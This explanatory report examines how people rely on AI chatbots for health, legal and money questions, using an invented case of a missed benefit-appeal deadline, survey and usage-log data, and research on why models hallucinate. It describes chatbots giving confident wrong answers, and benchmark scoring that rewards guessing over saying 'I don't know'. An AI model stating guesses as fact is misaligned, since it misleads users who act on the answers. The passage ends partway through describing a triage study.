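# Everyday reliance on AI chatbots and the risk of acting on wrong answers

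## How a chatbot's wrong answer becomes a person's decision

Everyday reliance on AI chatbots means asking a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini ordinary questions about health, money, law, travel or family, and letting the answers influence what one does. In an invented example, a benefits office rejects Dana's claim for help with her rent in a letter dated 1 March. She asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal, and it answers, with no sign of doubt, that she has 60 days, until 30 April. The actual limit for this benefit is 30 days, so her deadline is 31 March. Dana writes 30 April in her calendar, spends several weeks collecting bank statements, and submits her appeal on 14 April, two weeks late.

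The wrong date harmed Dana only because she planned around it and nothing corrected it in the six weeks that followed. Whether she was worse off for using the chatbot also depends on what she would have done with the letter without it.

### What Dana is talking to

The reply Dana received comes from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody writes a rule about rent appeals into it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long process of correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when its output is wrong. The finished model writes its reply by predicting one word at a time. It may produce "60 days" because many texts about appeals contain that phrase, which is one of several reasons a fluent sentence can contain a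 wrong figure. A wrong statement given with no sign of doubt is a confident error. When the model has made the content up, people often call it a hallucination. Dana's 60 days might be made up or might be the real limit for some other benefit, and she can't tell which from the reply.

A chatbot is a consumer product that a company builds around an LLM so that people can converse with it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes what the company adds to the LLM. Every conversation starts with standing instructions that the user did not write, which guide the style and limits of the replies. Many chatbots also search the web, attach the pages they find to the user's question and generate a reply from them. The reply can then include links, which help the user check it. Without links, the user faces what Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source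 barrier" and has to accept or reject the answer without seeing where it came from. Even with links, the reply can still misrepresent the page it cites, or draw on a page about a different benefit from the one the user asked about.

Dana could have received an AI answer without opening a chatbot. An AI search summary is an LLM-written answer that appears above the links on a search results page, whether or not the person asked for one. Google calls its version AI Overviews. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the summaries appear when the company's systems judge that they would be especially helpful, and users cannot turn them off. After searching, users can only choose a filter that shows just web links. Tangermann was still complaining about the lack of an off switch in November 2026, in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users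 Turn Off AI Overviews*. According to the same help page, readers can also continue from a summary into a conversation, so searching is now much like asking a chatbot.

The concern here is non-technical users, meaning anyone without training in how chatbots work or fail. Dana could have a doctorate in chemistry and still be one. So could a surgeon who asks a chatbot about a tax return. The term excludes professionals working in their own field, such as a surgeon asking about an operation or a lawyer using AI to draft a brief, because they can test an answer against what they already know.

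Non-technical users lack a sense of where chatbots fail. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. Chatbots encourage this assumption because they can do so many different tasks. If a chatbot wrote Dana an excellent cover letter in the morning, that is very little evidence that it will get benefit deadlines right in the evening, but it is the only evidence she has.

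### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a person's attitude about how dependable the chatbot is, and reliance is the behaviour of letting its answer shape a decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Dana might think chatbots are often wrong and still go by the chatbot's answer of 30 April, because the office's phone line is always busy and she is tired. She might also trust the chatbot completely and not rely on it, because her sister has offered to handle the appeal. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risks among the reasons other than trust that people rely on AI. A survey of whether people trust chatbots therefore does not measure how many of them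 act on the answers.

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Dana overrelied when she took 30 April as her deadline. If the chatbot had correctly given 31 March and she had dismissed it because a neighbour swore that everybody gets two months, she would have underrelied and still missed the deadline by two weeks. Identifying either mistake requires a correct answer to compare against. Ibrahim and colleagues note that there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer when people take a chatbot's word on life choices or ethical questions, which makes overreliance harder to detect.

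Counting accepted errors can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a person who consults it gets 85 right. Nine of the person's 15 mistakes come from accepting the chatbot's wrong answers, and six come from rejecting its right ones. By a simple count, overreliance is the main fault, but the person would have made only ten mistakes by accepting every answer.

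*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they go with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. It divides the loss from imperfect decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The person with 85 right answers has a serious discrimination problem, and a general warning to trust chatbots less could lower their score.

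Their framework assumes that the person has a view before seeing the recommendation. That is reasonable in an experiment, where participants can write down a first guess. It fits Dana badly, because she had no date in mind, which is why she asked. She can either act on the answer or look further.

Looking further has two parts, skepticism and verification. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines skepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against a source other than the chatbot. Dana could think that 60 days sounds generous and write it in the calendar anyway, which is skepticism without verification. She could also verify out of habit, without doubting the answer.

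Verification can also fail. If Dana searches the web and reads "60 days" on a page about a different benefit, she becomes surer of the wrong date. Asking the chatbot again is not verification, because the second reply comes from the same model. Google's help page recommends both asking several versions of a question and checking important information in more than one place. Only checking elsewhere would reliably have led Dana away from the chatbot and to the letter.

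People doubt an answer only when something prompts them to. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubt prompted by the response itself from doubt prompted by the type of content. A reply that gave Dana "60 days, until 31 March" would contradict itself, and she might notice. The reply she got was consistent and fluent, so only knowing that chatbots tend to get deadlines and rules wrong, or that a mistake here would be serious, could have made her stop.

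### From question to outcome

Dana's case runs through six steps.

1. Question. She asks how long she has to appeal a refusal of help with rent. She does not name the benefit or attach the letter.
2. Answer. The chatbot gives 60 days. It could have asked which benefit she meant.
3. Judgment. She decides, perhaps without noticing that she is deciding, that the answer is good enough.
4. Check. The correct deadline is on the second page of the refusal letter, which is in a drawer. She does not look.
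5. Action. She plans her April around the wrong date and lets 31 March go by.
6. Outcome. The office turns the appeal away as late. Perhaps it accepts late appeals for good reason and she loses only an afternoon, or perhaps she loses months of rent support.

Dana or someone else can interrupt the sequence at any point before the end. A friend might mention the 30-day limit, or the office might send a reminder. The steps are also less separate in practice. Someone who glances at a search summary while cooking may act on the answer while barely judging whether it is right.

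People don't always consult the right information, even when it is close by. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer misleading information, while the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible. The person who believes a wrong answer therefore does not always bear the loss, although Dana, who asked a general chatbot with no connection to the benefits office, would have a harder time finding someone to hold responsible.

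### What the mistakes cost, and compared with what

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. For wrong answers from chatbots, the steps above allow a finer breakdown:

Expected loss = number of questions × chance that the answer is wrong in a way that matters × chance that the person accepts it × chance that they act before anything corrects it × cost of the mistake

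Each chance applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. The chance of acceptance is therefore how often people accept an answer when it is wrong, which may differ a good deal from how often they accept answers in general.

Suppose, for illustration, that people ask chatbots a million questions about appeal deadlines, and 5 percent of the answers are wrong in a way that could cause a missed deadline. If people accept 60 percent of those 50,000 wrong answers, 30,000 people are misled. If half of them learn the truth in time, the other 15,000 miss their deadlines. At an average cost of $400 each, the expected loss is $6 million, or an average of $6 for each of the million questions.

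Because of the words "in a way that matters", this factor can't be measured just by a test that marks chatbot answers right or wrong. If the chatbot had told Dana she had 15 days, it would have been just as wrong, but she would have hurried and been on time. An answer that gave the correct date but left out a compulsory form could have caused her appeal to fail, even though everything it said was true.

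Because the terms multiply, a fall in one can offset a rise in another. If chatbots made half as many errors but people became twice as likely to accept the remaining ones, the expected loss would stay the same. People might well accept errors more readily as chatbots become more accurate, since a tool that is usually right gives them less reason to check.

Multiplying the average rate at which people follow wrong answers by the average cost of following them misstates the loss if the two are linked, as they probably are. Suppose that, of 1,000 wrong answers, 900 concern trivial matters and would cost $1 each if followed, and people follow 90 percent of them. The other 100 concern serious matters and would cost $1,000 each, but people follow only 20 percent of them because they take more care. The true loss is about $21,000, while multiplying the averages gives about $84,000, four times too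 much. The estimate would instead be too low if the people with most at stake checked least, for instance because they had no adviser to call. It is safer to calculate the loss separately for each kind of question and add up the results.

Even a correct figure for expected loss covers only the harm. The million questions also produced right answers, and some of those got people to file appeals they would otherwise have filed late or never. An appeal that arrives on time thanks to a chatbot gives nobody a reason to complain, so these gains are easy to miss. They belong in the sum, and so does the alternative:

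Net effect = (gains from right answers − expected loss) − (gains − losses from what people would have done otherwise)

Dana had several alternatives to the chatbot. A search engine might have taken her to the official page, or to the page for the wrong benefit. A friend might have remembered the time limit from their own appeal, made before the rules changed. A welfare adviser would very probably have known the answer, if Dana could get an appointment before 31 March. She might also have done nothing, in which case the wrong date did her little harm beyond the trouble of collecting her papers, because she would not have appealed without the chatbot.

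A chatbot with the same error rate can help or harm people overall, depending on what they would have done without it. Of the people behind the million questions, 15,000 missed their deadline after asking a chatbot. If 25,000 of the same people would have missed it after an ordinary web search, the chatbot prevented 10,000 missed deadlines, worth $4 million. If they would all have seen an adviser, and only 3,000 would have missed it, the chatbot caused 12,000 extra missed deadlines, at a cost of $4.8 million.

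Researchers can make this comparison in an experiment. Bengio and colleagues use the term "uplift study" for one that measures how people perform a task with an AI system against a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. Ideally, the control group, which works without the system, uses whatever its members would have used at home. Giving them no help would make the chatbot look more useful than it is, and giving them an expert on call would make it look less useful. Web search used to be an obvious baseline, but many searches now return an AI summary above the links, so a control group told to search as usual may also be reading an LLM's answer.

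## Who uses chatbots every day and what they ask

Estimating the expected loss from wrong answers starts with the number of questions people ask, and nobody has counted the ones that matter. Surveys show how many people use chatbots and for what purposes. Usage logs, the companies' stored records of what people typed, show how many messages people send and what they are about. The two give very different pictures of chatbot use, mostly because surveys count people and logs count messages.

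### Half of US adults, and a quarter every day

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers the general public in the United States. Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, 189 of them by phone, and published the results in June. It recruits its panel mainly by writing to random addresses, so people can't volunteer. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 percentage points. After refusals and dropouts at every stage since recruitment, only about 3 percent of the people Pew approached answered this survey. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct the results if AI enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to take part.

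Of these adults, 49 percent use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Twenty-four percent use one daily: 4 percent almost constantly, 12 percent several times a day and 8 percent about once a day. Another 10 percent use one several times a week and 15 percent less often.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) publish the wording of every question in their Pew survey and the group that answered it. Pew put its follow-up questions only to the 2,605 people who use chatbots, so each result can be given as a share of users or as a share of all adults, which is about half as large. News reports confuse the two. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) put daily use at about one in four users, but that is the share of all adults, and the share of users is about half.

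The table below gives Pew's results by purpose. The two age columns are shares of the whole age group, including people who never use a chatbot.

| Purpose | All adults | Chatbot users | Adults 18–29 | Adults 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% | 54% | 20% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% | 34% | 5% |
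| Medical advice | 20% | 42% | 27% | 11% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| News | 13% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% | 7% | 1% |

Pew also found that 38 percent of employed adults, and 63 percent of employed chatbot users, use a chatbot for tasks at work. Some of them are professionals working in their own field, who can judge the answers better than Dana could.

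The list has no item for law, money or travel. Dana's question about her appeal would count only as searching for information, along with questions about film actors and the boiling point of oil. Pew therefore gives a figure for medical advice but not for legal or financial advice, where a wrong date or rule can also be expensive.

### Age, confidence and the people who stay away

Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, as do 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those 65 and over. People aged 30 to 49 are catching up with the youngest adults, as only 41 percent of them used chatbots in 2024.

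The age columns include non-users, so they exaggerate how differently older users behave. Among over-65s, 11 percent seek medical advice from a chatbot and 23 percent use one at all, which means about 48 percent of users in that age group seek medical advice. The same calculation gives about 41 percent for adults under 30. The figures are rounded and the sample of older users is small, so the gap may mean nothing, but there is no sign that older users are less likely to ask medical questions. About 9 percent of users over 65 seek emotional support or advice, compared with 30 percent of users under 30. Older people tend to have more serious illnesses and take more medicines, so a wrong medical answer probably does them more harm on average.

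In Pew's upper-income group, 66 percent use chatbots, compared with 41 percent in the lower-income group. Men and women are about equally likely to use them, but men are more likely to do so daily (27 percent compared with 20 percent).

When Pew asked chatbot users how confident they were in their ability to use chatbots, 37 percent said extremely or very confident, 46 percent said somewhat confident, and 16 percent said not too confident or not at all confident. Confidence falls with age: nearly half of users under 30 are extremely or very confident, compared with about a quarter of those over 65.

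The question was about the person's own skill, so these answers don't measure trust in what chatbots say. Pew also found that 58 percent of users think chatbots make them better informed and 10 percent think chatbots make them less informed. People can only report the errors they noticed, so if Pew had called Dana in the middle of March, she could honestly have said that the chatbot had kept her well informed.

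The 2,502 people who do not use chatbots rated five possible reasons for not using them. Sixty percent called lack of interest a major reason, 54 percent concern about their personal information, 45 percent distrust of chatbots' accuracy, 29 percent not knowing how to use them, and 3 percent fear that others would judge them. Another 30 percent called inaccuracy a minor reason. People could give several reasons, so Pew's figures don't show how many would start using chatbots if the answers became more reliable. Probably few would start soon, since two thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months.

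Some adults who don't use chatbots still read LLM-written answers when they search. Sixty percent of adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30 percent say they don't and 10 percent are not sure. Even if every chatbot user also read the summaries, 11 percent of adults would read them without using a chatbot. Among over-65s, 38 percent read summaries and 23 percent use chatbots, so the minimum is 15 percent. The true figures must be higher, because some chatbot users skip the summaries. Some people who avoid chatbots out of distrust are therefore very likely reading text from the same kind of model in their search results.

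### Questions about health

Pew asked about health again in a second survey, of 3,488 adults, between 22 and 28 June 2026. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 34 percent of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common was getting health information quickly, at 28 percent of all adults. A quarter use them to try to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22 percent to look for information about treatments, 22 percent to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20 percent to understand lab results. Cost is a reason for 22 percent, and 18 percent ask about things they are uncomfortable talking about.

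The smallest of the eight groups may be the most important for the risk of harm. Fifteen percent of adults, or more than four in ten of those who use chatbots for health, use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. If a chatbot falsely reassures one of them about a chest pain, that person may never see a doctor, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis already has a doctor who can correct a misunderstanding.

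Use of chatbots for health rises with education, from 23 percent of people with high school or less to 34 percent of those with some college and 44 percent of four-year graduates. It also rises with income, from 28 percent in the lower tier to 48 percent in the upper. So the people most likely to ask a chatbot about their health are, on the whole, those who can most easily afford a doctor. This limits the harm from wrong answers, because more of these users can get advice elsewhere, but it also limits the benefit, because free answers help most when people have no other source of advice.

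Of the people who use chatbots for health, 95 percent (about 32 percent of all adults) call the information at least somewhat helpful, including 47 percent who call it extremely or very helpful. These ratings are weak evidence that the answers are right, because people who found a chatbot useless have probably stopped asking it about their health and so aren't counted, and a person can find a wrong answer very helpful until something goes wrong.

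OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published counts of the health messages the chatbot receives. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including claims, billing and eligibility, which are similar to Dana's question. Over four weeks in late 2025, ChatGPT also received more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from US "hospital deserts", which are places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Without the chatbot, some of the people there would face a long drive or a wait.

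### What people type into ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is the main study of the messages people send to chatbots. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, and the Harvard economist David Deming also took part. The study covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it.

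The researchers did not read the conversations. Software removed identifying information, and then an LLM labeled each message by whether it concerned work, which of 24 topics it belonged to, and what the user wanted. A message such as "and for two people?" means little alone, so the model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. To test the labels, the researchers compared the model's choices with those of human judges on a separate set of conversations.

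OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI appears to have confused messages with conversations in its summary.

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in the year to mid-2025. Work messages more than tripled, but non-work messages grew eightfold. Most of that growth came from existing users, who used ChatGPT more for private matters as time went on, and a smaller part came from new users.

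Three topics make up nearly 80 percent of conversations. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the shares:

- Practical guidance makes up about 29 percent. This is advice fitted to the person, such as a workout plan, and it includes tutoring, which alone accounts for about a tenth of all messages.
- Seeking information grew from 14 to 24 percent in a year. It is the nearest thing to a web search, and covers questions such as what to look for in a health plan.
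- Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent. In two thirds of these messages people ask ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text that they supply, so they already know roughly what the result should contain.

Computer programming accounts for 4.2 percent of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 percent, and games and role-play for 0.4 percent.

The researchers also sorted messages by intent. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request a piece of work, such as a draft or some code, and "expressing" messages do neither. Asking accounted for 49 percent of messages, doing for 40 percent and expressing for 11 percent. Dana's message was an asking message, the kind where a confident error can lead directly to a bad decision. At the mid-2025 volume of about 2.5 billion messages a day, 49 percent is more than 1.2 billion. Many of these presumably concern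 recipes, homework and trivia, where an error does little harm, but the labels do not separate them from questions about medicines and deadlines.

At this scale, even a small percentage is a large number of messages. The 1.9 percent about relationships and personal reflection comes to almost 50 million messages a day. Health insurance, at up to 1.9 million messages a week, would be only about one message in ten thousand.

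The study leaves out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The last exclusion is a limitation for this report because people who never log in probably include many occasional users with little experience of how chatbots fail. The sample is also young, with users aged 18 to 25 sending nearly half of the messages.

### What has changed since mid-2025

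OpenAI has kept publishing this kind of data under the name Signals. Its *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, up from 700 million weekly users a year earlier. Practical guidance, writing and information seeking are still the leading uses. Making and analysing images and other media is the fastest-growing use and accounts for 7.8 percent of messages.

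Outside work, asking is still the largest category of ChatGPT use. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it, so the title *From asking to doing* fits work but could give the wrong impression of everyday use.

The shift towards private use also continued, at least for a while. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a steady decline in the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025, based on a sample of 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found the balance in line with past trends in the first quarter. Part of the decline may come from work messages leaving the sample, which happens when an employer buys company accounts or a programmer moves to Codex, OpenAI's separate coding tool. The work share then falls even if nobody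 does less work with AI. The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and still omits these messages.

The average user is getting older. In almost every country, people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year before, and in France and Czechia their share rose by more than ten percentage points. Under-35s still sent the largest share in early 2026, so the shift is limited so far, but it brings in more people with mortgages, chronic illnesses and elderly parents.

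People also ask about more things the longer they use a chatbot. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

### Outside the United States

Adoption has grown fastest, in relative terms, in poorer countries. According to OpenAI, by May 2025 the growth rate in the lowest-income countries was more than four times that in the highest-income ones, and its June 2026 figures also show faster growth in countries with lower human development. Growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that India is one of ChatGPT's largest user bases. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

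Relative growth tends to be higher in countries that start with few users. A country that goes from one million users to five million has grown fivefold, while one that goes from 50 million to 100 million has only doubled but has added over twelve times as many people. OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person is a better guide to how intensively people use ChatGPT. In the first quarter of 2026, Japan rose from 43rd to 35th, Haiti from 91st to 82nd and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. The two poorer countries started from low positions, and a change in rank doesn't show how large the remaining gap in usage is.

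These rankings also don't show what share of a country's adults use a chatbot, which Pew measures for the United States, because a few people may send many of the messages. They leave out other companies' chatbots and countries where ChatGPT does not operate, such as China. In some countries, such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, messages come disproportionately from people with typically masculine names.

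### Why the figures disagree

The share of Americans who use chatbots depends on how use is defined. In the same February survey, 49 percent ever use them, 34 percent use them at least several times a week, and 24 percent use them daily. A poll of the same population that asks about the past month or week will get a number somewhere in that range, depending on how many infrequent users happened to use a chatbot in that period.

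The wording of the survey question also changed. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and asked only people who had heard at least a little about them. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up should answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the rise from 33 to 49 percent probably understates the real increase. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, reported for ABC News that 49 percent "have used" chatbots before, which describes the 2026 result in the wording of the 2024 question.

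In a February Pew survey, 20 percent of adults said they use chatbots for medical advice, and in a June Pew survey, 34 percent said they use them for health. Some of the gap may be growth over four months, but most of it is probably due to how the questions were asked. In February "medical advice" was one item among others, while in June people were asked about eight specific reasons and counted if they said yes to any of them. Someone who pastes in blood test results and asks what they mean may not think of that as medical advice, and a list can also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The June figure is better for estimating how many people bring health questions to chatbots at all, and the single items are better for estimating how many bring a particular kind.

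The widest apparent gap is between surveys and logs. In Pew's survey, 20 percent of US chatbot users say they seek emotional support or advice, while in OpenAI's logs only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. Both figures can be right because Pew counts people and OpenAI counts messages. Suppose 100 people send 1,000 messages each in a year, and 20 of them each send 95 messages about their relationships. Then 20 percent of the people write about relationships, and those messages make up 1.9 percent of the total.

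The labels widen the gap further because each message gets only one topic, so a request to soften a text to an estranged sister could easily count as writing. The populations also differ, since Pew's users are American adults who use any chatbot, while OpenAI's are ChatGPT account holders worldwide.

Self-reports have errors that logs avoid. People forget, round up, or keep quiet about a question that embarrassed them, and the tenth of adults who are unsure whether they read AI summaries cannot report their exposure accurately. Logs contain the exact words Dana typed, but they omit things she could report herself, such as the refusal letter in her drawer or the date she wrote in her calendar.

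## Why chatbots state wrong answers confidently

Dana's question did not include her deadline, so the figure of 60 days came either from the model's training or from a web page it found. Either source can lead to a wrong figure in a well-written sentence, and the way companies test their models makes "I don't know" a less common reply than it should be.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

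A model trained to predict text would still state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to give high probability to text like its training text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so with enough examples the model gets them right even in new sentences. But it cannot work out a person's birthday from other people's, however many examples it has, because birthdays follow no pattern.

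The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into true and false. The model sorts a set of statements, half true and half false, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. When the model misses a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability. Its probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so the missing share goes to other statements. Most of those are false. Each person has one right birthday, for example, and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. A model that missorts 10 percent of birthday statements should get about 20 percent or more wrong when it writes them.

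For facts without a pattern, the share that appear exactly once in the training text gives another estimate of how often a model will be wrong. Suppose the text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing then puts the chance that the next birthday statement concerns someone new at about 20 percent. When many people appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that imitates the text will supply a date for them too, and the date will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of such birthdays wrong. They note that models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times.

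In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Dana's deadline also follows no pattern, because the name of a rent benefit does not indicate whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 or 60 days. If the training text stated the rule for her benefit once but mentioned "60 days" on thousands of pages about other appeals, the wrong figure could easily be more probable.

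Some errors have causes other than rarity. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which is probably why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models also reproduce mistakes in their training text. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a wrong answer can be a familiar human misconception rather than a random guess. For example, if people who believe, like Dana's neighbour, that everybody gets two months have said so on forums, a model may repeat it.

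### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, companies train the model further to follow instructions and make fewer errors. This stage, called post-training, removes many falsehoods, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because of the scoring rules in the tests that companies use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

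Suppose the model estimates a 40 percent chance that Dana's limit is 60 days, and a lower chance for every alternative. On such a test, "60 days" earns 0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 4 percent. Over 1,000 questions like hers, a model that always guesses scores about 400 points and gives about 600 wrong answers, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores zero.

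Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. The test's designer chooses a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, then:

Average score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For Dana's question, at 40 percent confidence:

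| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for "60 days" | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | "60 days" |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | "I don't know" |

In the third row, the calculation is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version in *Nature*, uses 3.

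The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer.

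Tests that count only right answers also discourage companies from fixing the problem. The researchers tried a simple remedy of having a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71 to 61 percent, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 on a scale that deducts a point for each wrong answer. A company that adopted the remedy would have a more reliable product that ranked lower on accuracy. Nine of the ten influential tests that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

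### Objections and adoption

The proposal assumes that a model can act on a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

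Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. A chatbot that had learned only to decline more often would also fail Dana, by withholding many correct answers.

Larger models do better at this. In the *Nature* paper, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The researchers concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. Dana did not write that she wanted an answer only if it was at least 75 percent likely to be right, so the model has to infer how serious a mistake would be for her.

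Some testers have nevertheless begun to penalise wrong answers. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when a model is more than 50 percent confident. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a similar test, AA-Omniscience. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added it to version 4.0 of its overall index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know".

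Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, at 79 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. It therefore measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent, presumably because it declines most questions. A low rate is useful only in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

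### Why the wording does not reveal the error

In a sentence such as "You have 60 days to appeal, until 30 April", almost everything except the number follows a pattern. A chatbot has processed many sentences of official advice, so it reproduces their grammar and tone well whether or not it has the right number. A clerk who didn't know the rule would probably hesitate, which makes a person's fluency some evidence of knowledge, but a chatbot's fluency is evidence only that it has learned how such sentences are usually written.

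Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity partly predicts whether its answer is true, and they note that pretrained models are often well calibrated, while post-trained ones may not be. But it is difficult to get this information about reliability into the reply. Hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking Dana which benefit she meant would each have served her better than a bare refusal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) likewise argues that a model in conversation with a person should communicate its uncertainty honestly.

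Asking a model how sure it is does not solve this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care. Each model received 112 invented psychiatric cases, each in one long message with all the relevant facts. It had to choose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours and immediate assessment. It also had to give its reasons and rate its confidence.

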